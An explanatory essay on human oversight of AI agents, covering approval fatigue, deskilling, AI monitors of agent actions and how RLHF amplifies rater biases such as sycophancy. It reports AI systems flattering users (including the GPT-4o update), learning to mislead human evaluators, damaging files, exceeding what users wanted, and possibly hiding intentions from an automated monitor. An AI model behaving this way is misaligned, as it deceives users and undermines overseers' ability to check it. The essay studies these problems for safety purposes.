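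People seem to check an AI's work more carefully after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants were often confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the researchers' earlier interviews, in which one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

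### What users of coding agents approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93%. These rates are weaker evidence of fatigue than they may seem, because a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.8%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, draws on interviews and other evidence to suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. The approval rate alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

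By comparison, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, or they may just have more opinions about plans than about shell commands. Both may be true, and both suggest that it is better to ask for people's judgement on plans than on individual commands.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI has seen the same with its coding agent, Codex, which works inside a restricted area of the computer (a sandbox) and asks before acting outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI in which manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times. Some users respond by giving the agent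 full access. A sizeable minority at the company had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command to run a setup script but not what the script would do.

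*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

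### Whether doctors lose their skill

Much of the public worry about deskilling comes from one study of colonoscopy. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, examinations were done with or without AI depending on their date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the change. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% (of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained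 after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, though, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean.

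In the same study, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below their rate of 28.4% before the AI was introduced. In randomised trials, detection was about 8 percentage points higher with such systems than without them. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection in the study both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that doctors in the trials may have become worse at unaided examinations because they used AI on other days, which would have made the AI look more helpful than it was.

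A later trial in Norway found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. It measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
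| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group differed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 falls below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is still possible, and the two studies counted different things.

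Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish effect may be temporary. If so, "deskilling" is probably the wrong word. A doctor who recovers once the AI is gone still knew how to find adenomas but was probably looking less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation, that doctors become less motivated, focused and responsible, is also mostly about attention.

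Attention can fade within a day. At a Montreal hospital, doctors using AI found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones, according to *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day, so AI gave no advantage, on average, after the third procedure.

A separate worry is that trainees who learn with AI will never acquire the skill. Evidence from colonoscopy offers little support for this so far. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reports that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, though it studied only six doctors. But a doctor using AI still steers the instrument and watches the same screen, whereas a programmer using an agent may write no code for weeks. One of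 Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described this and said their coding skills were getting rusty. There is much less evidence for deskilling than for fatigue. In medicine, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of today's agents worsens both approval fatigue and the loss of skill. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging plans, commands and results that arrive faster than they can read them. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the operator is left with the rare and difficult cases.

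Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Tired users approve plans that are easy to skim. If a developer trains the agent on those approvals, much as RLHF uses raters' choices, the agent will produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, and users will check even less. This could happen without anyone intending it. The loop is a hypothesis, and they don't measure it in a deployed system.

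They propose six kinds of change, some for the developers of agents and some for the organisations that use them.

| Change | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Friction at important moments | Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or say what evidence would change their mind |
| Fewer and better-chosen decisions | The agent acts freely within set limits and presents related changes for review together |
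| Monitoring of the overseer | Employers track review times and plant known errors |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI and learn to notice when their attention slips |
| Scheduling | Overseers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers have the right expertise, no stake in approval and no output targets |

Planting errors looks the most useful of these, because an employer could use it to check whether the others work. If the reviewer with 200 requests a day also got two fake harmful ones, they would face ten tests in a working week. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful requests would catch nine of the ten on average, and one who catches 40% would catch four. The plants would also make harmful-looking requests about six times as common, which might keep the reviewer alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace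 surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without overseeing any better. The case for recording one's own view first is weaker, since it brought no overall gain in the heart-sound trial.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper's answer is that a search engine returns documents to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That seems right about how difficult it is to oversee an agent. But the paper's slogan, "Oversight degrades the overseer", goes further than the evidence, at least if it means a lasting loss of skill.

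### Intervening only when needed

Mitchell and colleagues want people to make fewer and better decisions, and so do the companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that overseers don't have to approve every action, so long as they can intervene when it matters. New users of Claude Code automatically approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking each step and instead watch for problems.

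That may be true, but we can't tell from a count of interruptions whether users stop harmful actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who don't approve actions before they run also have more of them left to interrupt.

The better argument is that most actions can be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible. If the same share held for the reviewer with 200 requests a day, one or two would need close reading.

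Developers increasingly use another AI model to pick those out. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans. In the test with planted commands, the automatic check blocked 89% of them. At that rate, 11 of the example's 100 harmful actions would get through in a year, about as many as an alert reviewer would miss and far fewer than a tired one would. Real cases can be harder, and an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless.

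These companies also earn more when agents run without stopping. Hembree (2026) makes this point about Amazon in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*. Amazon security engineer Eric Brandwine says that people who repeatedly approve agent actions soon do it poorly. He would instead give agents tight permissions, keep full logs, and hold whoever launches an agent responsible for everything it does. This approach gives people a reason to set the agent up carefully, but it doesn't help them notice when it goes wrong.

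Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Bainbridge's irony applies to these reviewers, who will have had little practice if agents do the routine work and other models check it. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular work without AI, which might keep reviewers capable but would use up some of the time that the agents save.

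## How raters' biases enter a trained model

If a developer trains an agent on approvals from tired users, the agent may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Training can also teach a model any other preference that raters share, and can amplify it. The best-studied example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. Raters may prefer agreeable answers only slightly, and without noticing, but the trained model can endorse most of its users' mistakes.

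### From choices to scores

The formula that turns scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, P = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians. Training a reward model amounts to running it backwards. The developer knows how often raters chose A and needs the scores that would explain it:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

The gap is 0.12 if raters choose A 53% of the time and 0.5 if they choose it 62% of the time.

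Suppose a user has made a mistake that answer A endorses and answer B corrects. Raters choose A 62% of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder, so the reward model scores A half a point higher than B. The model has fitted the raters' choices correctly, and hiring more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

Some raters may also choose A because they share the user's belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, but they don't test this.

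### From scores to behaviour

The main result of Shapira and colleagues concerns the next step, in which training pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. They analyse an ideal version of training that finds the best trade-off between a high score and staying close to the original model. This ideal multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. For any given prompt, the rate of a behaviour changes by

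E_trained[*g*] − E_original[*g*] = Cov_original(*g*, e^(*βr*)) / *Z*

- *g* is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour, here endorsing the user's mistake, and 0 if it doesn't. E[*g*] is the average of *g*, which is the share of answers that endorse the mistake. The labels "original" and "trained" refer to the model before and after this training.
- *r* is the reward model's score for the answer.
- *β* is the strength of optimisation. A higher *β* lets the model move further from its original behaviour in pursuit of a high score.
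- e^(*βr*) is the exponentiated reward, which grows much faster than the score itself when *β* is large.
- Cov_original is the covariance across the original model's answers. It is positive if answers that endorse the mistake tend to have a higher exponentiated reward than answers that don't.
- *Z* is the average of e^(*βr*) across the original model's answers. It is always positive, so it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

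The proof starts from the average of *g* after the reweighting, which is E_original[*g* × e^(*βr*)] / *Z*. Subtracting E_original[*g*] leaves the covariance of *g* and e^(*βr*), divided by *Z*.

When an answer either endorses the mistake or doesn't, the change becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *Z*

where *p* is the share of the original model's answers that endorse the mistake, *m*₁ is the average of e^(*βr*) among those answers, and *m*₀ is the average among the rest.

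Suppose 30% of the original answers endorse the mistake and score 1.0, while the other 70% correct it and score 0.5. At strength 2, *m*₁ is e², or about 7.39, *m*₀ is e, or about 2.72, and *Z* is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72, or about 4.12. Agreement with the mistake rises by 0.21 × 4.67 / 4.12, or about 0.24, from 30% to about 54%. At strength 4, it rises to about 76%. The table shows how the result depends on the raters' preference, starting from 30% in each case.

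| How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Score gap | Agreement at strength 2 | At strength 4 | At strength 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 53% | 0.12 | 35% | 41% | 59% |
| 62% | 0.5 | 54% | 76% | 98% |

The effect disappears when *m*₁ equals *m*₀ and reverses when corrections earn the higher exponentiated reward. It also shrinks when the original model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then close to zero. Strong optimisation can still make a rare behaviour more common. With a score gap of 0.5, a model that originally endorses the mistake 1% of the time would do so about 3% of the time at optimisation strength 2 and about 7% at strength 4.

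Average scores don't always predict whether optimisation will increase or reduce agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers score 0.3 and the other 10% score 2, for an average of 0.47, while every correction scores 0.5. Very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. Optimisation at strength 2 would raise it from 30% to 53%, mostly by making the rare answers that score 2 more common.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour mistakes, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured the correction on most questions. The researchers then drew several ordinary answers to each question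 and kept the one with the highest score. As predicted, drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to endorse the mistake on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, and less likely to do so on the others.

### What raters reward by mistake

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) helped establish that raters' choices contribute to sycophancy. The researchers used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected which answer the rater chose. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of the rater's choice, although no single feature shifted the probability of that choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, some forms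 of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

Newer evidence suggests that raters like flattery less than this history implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of comparisons. They also graded whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. The last column shows how often the preferred answer was more agreeable minus how often it was less agreeable, for mistaken claims about morals or relationships.

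| Comparisons | Raters | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Difference when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

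Excluding the remaining cases, where the two answers were equally agreeable, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. By the arithmetic above, training can amplify preferences of this size. But much of the preference occurs where agreement is appropriate, and it clearly depends on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. The danger is that a model trained on such data learns to agree in general from cases where the user happened to be right.

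Format also affects which answers raters choose. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found that when only one of two answers used a structured format such as a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one answer contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

Reward models can also exaggerate the preferences they learn from raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add length, structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. On average, people slightly disliked the added features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a reward model scored answers with them higher (+0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Raters seem to have chosen answers with jargon partly for other reasons, and the reward models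 learned to reward the jargon itself.

Reward models also favor confident answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five reward models could pick the correct answer over incorrect ones. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models otherwise got right, they agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. The study tested finished reward models, so it doesn't show how much of this came from raters.

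Rewarding a model for convincing raters can also make its mistakes harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after this training. People's error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The models are old by now, but a developer who repeats the process will get the next round of comparisons from people who are worse at telling the model's good answers from its bad ones.

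### Errors that raters don't notice

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal such biases. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants noticed 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One person praised the accuracy of an answer that called Lucifer a planet, even though they had picked the other answer.

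Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, so their explanations are a poor guide to what influenced them. It doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. Participants had to remember unfamiliar text because the second page didn't show the two answers side by side, and some of their justifications still fitted the answer they had originally chosen.

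If raters' errors were only random, they would do limited damage. When Wu reversed random choices in a training set, the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved only after about one-sixth of the choices were reversed for a small reward model, and one-third for a larger one. The usual check, how often the reward model picks the answer that raters preferred, barely detected the reversals, falling by only 0.9 points when 10% of choices were reversed. But random errors can also strengthen a bias. When half the choices were reversed, leaving no real preference in the data, one reward model's scores followed answer length more closely than before.

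Errors that all go in the same direction are worse than random ones, because averaging doesn't remove them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could cause such errors. Many raters work for the same few contractors, under similar schedules and pay, and some may read distressing material for hours. Raters in these conditions might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical help.

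Suppose strain affects 20% of comparisons and makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Raters who would otherwise be evenly split will then choose it 53% of the time overall, and collecting more comparisons won't change that. The middle row of the table on optimisation strength shows this case, with 30% rising to 59% at strength 10.

Developers often check quality by measuring how often raters agree with each other, but this wouldn't reveal the problem. Two unaffected raters comparing equally good answers will agree half the time. Two strained raters who each choose the comforting answer 65% of the time will agree 54.5% of the time, so they will look slightly more reliable.

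Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In a calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Together, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation is an assumption, and nobody has measured the proposed effect in RLHF data. Most of the evidence on strain comes from content moderators, who do different work. But a developer with timestamps and rater identities could test the idea fairly easily by checking whether preferences drift during a shift or change together across a contractor's staff.

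### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolates the thumbs-up reward. It also thought that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. An effect from memory is plausible, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found across 14 models that adding a matching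 profile of the user just before the question made the models wrongly agree more often, by about 7 percentage points, with no further training.

One of OpenAI's checks on the update shared the bias. Before launch, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But if people reward flattery when they rate answers, they will probably also reward it when they try the finished model, so the users' approval wasn't independent evidence. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and it went ahead. It completed the launch on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday. It has since said it will block launches over problems like this even when user tests look good.

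### Penalising agreement

If the reward model overvalues agreement, the obvious correction is to subtract something from the score of agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a mistake:

*λ* = (1/*β*) ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)

or zero if *m*₁ is no larger than *m*₀. In the example this comes to 0.5, exactly the score gap, and agreement stays at 30%. The original model's sycophancy remains, since the penalty removes only what training would have added.

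The formula applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so the developer needs a way to identify them, which is hard on the questions where raters are unreliable. Penalising all agreement would also prevent training from increasing the model's agreement with users who are right. Suppose the original model agrees with these users 90% of the time, and raters favour those answers by the same 0.5. Training at strength 2 would raise the rate to 96% without the penalty, but leave it at 90% with the penalty.

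Fein and colleagues ran into this trade-off when they tried to remove agreement with users from their reward models. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes one kind of answer from another, and deletes it. It worked fairly well for length and expressions of doubt. For agreement, they couldn't reduce support for users' wrong answers without also reducing support for right ones or causing some other harm.

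Training on corrective examples can overshoot too. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training comparisons in which the padded, vague or flattering answer always lost. The reward models then matched people better on vagueness, jargon and length. But their disagreement with people on sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they had already favoured flattery less than people did.

### When the bias moves

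Length is easier to measure than agreement, but penalizing it can make a model more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

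A likely explanation is that hedges add words and reward models score hedged answers lower anyway, so dropping them was an easy way for the model to raise its reward. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to reason. Its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the training had worked.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell whether correcting a reward has removed a bias or replaced it with a new one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The new bias shows up only in what the model writes after training on the corrected reward. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward to train a model, or at least to select answers, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. They surveyed 30 published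 corrections and found that none came with enough evidence to show that the bias was gone. Some of them may still have worked, and several did improve the model's answers.

### Letting an AI judge weigh the comparisons

Another approach leaves the reward alone and gives less influence to suspect comparisons. In Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, an AI judge estimates how likely it is that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The researchers turn this estimate into a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and put it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

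P = 1 / (1 + e^−*w*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

When *w* is near zero, the formula predicts an even split whatever the scores are, so the comparison barely changes the scores. The judge looks at both the question and the answer the rater chose, so if a question often leads people into an error but the rater avoids it, the comparison keeps its full weight.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger known biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training on these raters' preferences, the model chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with the usual fixed weight lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the judge's weights raised it to 67.6%.

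These large gains came under favourable conditions. Each question had a known correct answer, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it was systematically wrong. The method also depended on the judge detecting the bias. Accuracy improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

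Sycophancy could be one of the harder biases for AI to correct, because AI judges are sycophantic too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models, acting as judges, preferred the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. When Wu pressed AI judges to abandon a preference they had just stated, the typical judge switched 91% of the time. Newer judges may do better, but instructions that sound harmless can still make the trained model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained one small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and another with judges that played those qualities down. The first model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked the values most likely to have this effect, so 3 points is probably towards the high end for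 that setup.

### Writing the criteria down

People can't tell from a single score why one answer beats another. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) replaced the single score with a weighted sum of scores, each for a described behaviour. They turned Anthropic's constitution, a published document on how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria. AI judges scored answers on the 89 criteria that mattered most for the experiments, and the researchers estimated each criterion's weight from AI rankings of the same answers.

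For Google's Gemma 3, one of the three models tested, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy and the model had used the constitution to rank the answers. Nobody would have seen this in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could change the weight to a penalty. After training, all three models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for types of text that the training had left out.

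The sycophancy scoring may also avoid some of the harm of discouraging a model from agreeing with users who are right. The judge compared the model's answer with new answers to the same question, asked without the user's opinion, and checked whether the substance had changed. A model that would have agreed anyway gets no penalty. The test doesn't catch a model that makes the user's mistake even without seeing the user's opinion, because that mistake comes from ignorance rather than sycophancy.

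A list of criteria can control only the behaviours on it, and optimisation may shift to one that nobody listed. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on the best of a fixed set of answers, which optimises the reward less strongly than full RLHF does, so their experiment is weak evidence of how often that would happen. Someone also has to decide which weights are mistakes. This was easy for sycophancy because the constitution had already settled the question, but an unexpected weight could just as well reflect something raters care about.

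## Telling a bias from a value

An AI system that corrects people's errors has to know which of their choices are errors. Suppose the hospital's pharmacists dismiss nine out of ten warnings from the dose checker. They may have stopped reading the warnings, or they may have judged correctly that most of them are useless. The software should make warnings harder to dismiss in the first case and give fewer of them in the second, but the log of dismissals could look the same in both.

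Inferring someone's goals from their behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that the task would remain hard even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. A perfect model of the person would only reproduce what they do, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, an AI also needs a model of those mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". A crude model of mistakes is good enough for driving somewhere, where people mostly choose well and the AI can treat their mistakes as noise, but Christiano doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

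### Three explanations of a dessert

Suppose a person takes the dessert at every dinner. Skipping it is worth 0 to them, and nobody knows what the dessert is worth.

| Value of dessert | Way of choosing | Predicted behaviour | What a helpful AI would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Takes the option with the highest value | Dessert every time | Order dessert |
| −1 | Takes the option with the lowest value | Dessert every time | Keep dessert away |
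| 0 | Takes dessert out of habit | Dessert every time | Either, since it makes no difference |

Each explanation gives the observed behaviour a probability of 1, so observing it can't change the odds between them. An observer who starts out thinking the person is 100 times as likely to want dessert as to want to avoid it will still think so after watching a thousand dinners.

Watching the person in other situations doesn't help either. If they refuse a $30 dessert, perhaps they choose well and don't think it is worth the money. But they would also refuse it if they thought it was worth the money and always chose badly, or if they ate dessert out of habit except when it was expensive.

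Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in general in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They call a person's behaviour in every situation a policy, π, and represent the person's goals by a reward function, *R*. A planner, *p*, turns goals into behaviour, so that *p*(*R*) = π. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce π whatever goals it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goals. Whatever the AI then does, it falls short of some goal the person might have by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

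### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Someone who always picks the worst option is a far-fetched explanation. When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that the rule fails here:

1. A program that contains a person's goals and way of choosing needs only a short addition to produce their behaviour.
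2. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a short addition to produce an empty explanation of it, such as "the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do".
3. The empty explanations are therefore almost as short as any explanation can be.
4. A realistic explanation has to say which behaviour is biased and by how much. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so a realistic explanation is longer.
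5. A preference for short explanations would therefore favour an empty one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are nearly the shortest, assuming a programming language in which the additions are short. They argue, but don't prove, that a realistic explanation is longer. Their evidence is that biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate goals from errors.

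This part of the argument is open to doubt. A realistic explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to produce behaviour as complicated as a person's. The same reasoning may also imply that simplicity is useless in physics, because physicists could "explain" the universe with a law saying that whatever happens, happens. Few people accept that conclusion.

But a more troubling result, which doesn't depend on this step, is that simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. If a planner *p* and a reward function *R* explain someone's behaviour, reversing both explains it equally well, because (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The reversal adds very little to the length of the program.

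To tell a bias from a value, an AI needs an assumption that it can't get from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and compare the need for it to David Hume's argument that facts alone never tell us what ought to be. People evidently make such assumptions about each other, since they often agree on what someone wants and where that person went wrong.

### Asking people what they want

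The theorem still applies if the dessert eater tells the AI, "I wish I could stop," because speech is also behaviour. To treat the remark as evidence, the AI has to assume that the person is sincere and knows what they want. This assumption is usually reasonable, and it is much weaker than assuming that people always choose well.

It is less reasonable when people don't have a settled preference to report. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), people construct their preferences from reasons and values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) similarly holds that people often form preferences while reflecting on a new situation, and uses conversations with a language model to help them do so. This may produce better answers, but the model's questions can influence the preferences they are meant to reveal. People can also be wrong about choices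 they have just made, like the raters who defended answers they had rejected.

People also regret choices and revise them. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants whose choices broke those rules could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rules, which is good evidence that they saw the original choices as mistakes. But *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that others stand by such choices.

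Relying on regret means assuming the later judgement is better. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economics paper, suggests that this depends on why the person's preferences changed. Their earlier preferences seem the right ones to use if they gave in to temptation, but the later ones seem right if they fell ill or became a parent. To tell these cases apart, an AI would again need a view about which changes are mistakes.

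### Building in the errors, or learning them

Another approach is to tell the AI what kinds of error to expect. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value and a higher *k* means more impatience. In one test, a character ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On the way to the café, the character took a long detour around a donut shop, as someone who expected to be tempted might. Counting the visits would suggest a preference for donuts, but it ignores the detour.

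The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought so. Both figures are too close to an even split to show much agreement. The researchers also had only people's judgements to check the model against, so an error that most people make about each other would count as a correct answer.

An AI that assumes the wrong human bias can do worse than one that assumes none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical student who allows a month for a paper, expects to need two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. An AI that expects people to overvalue immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

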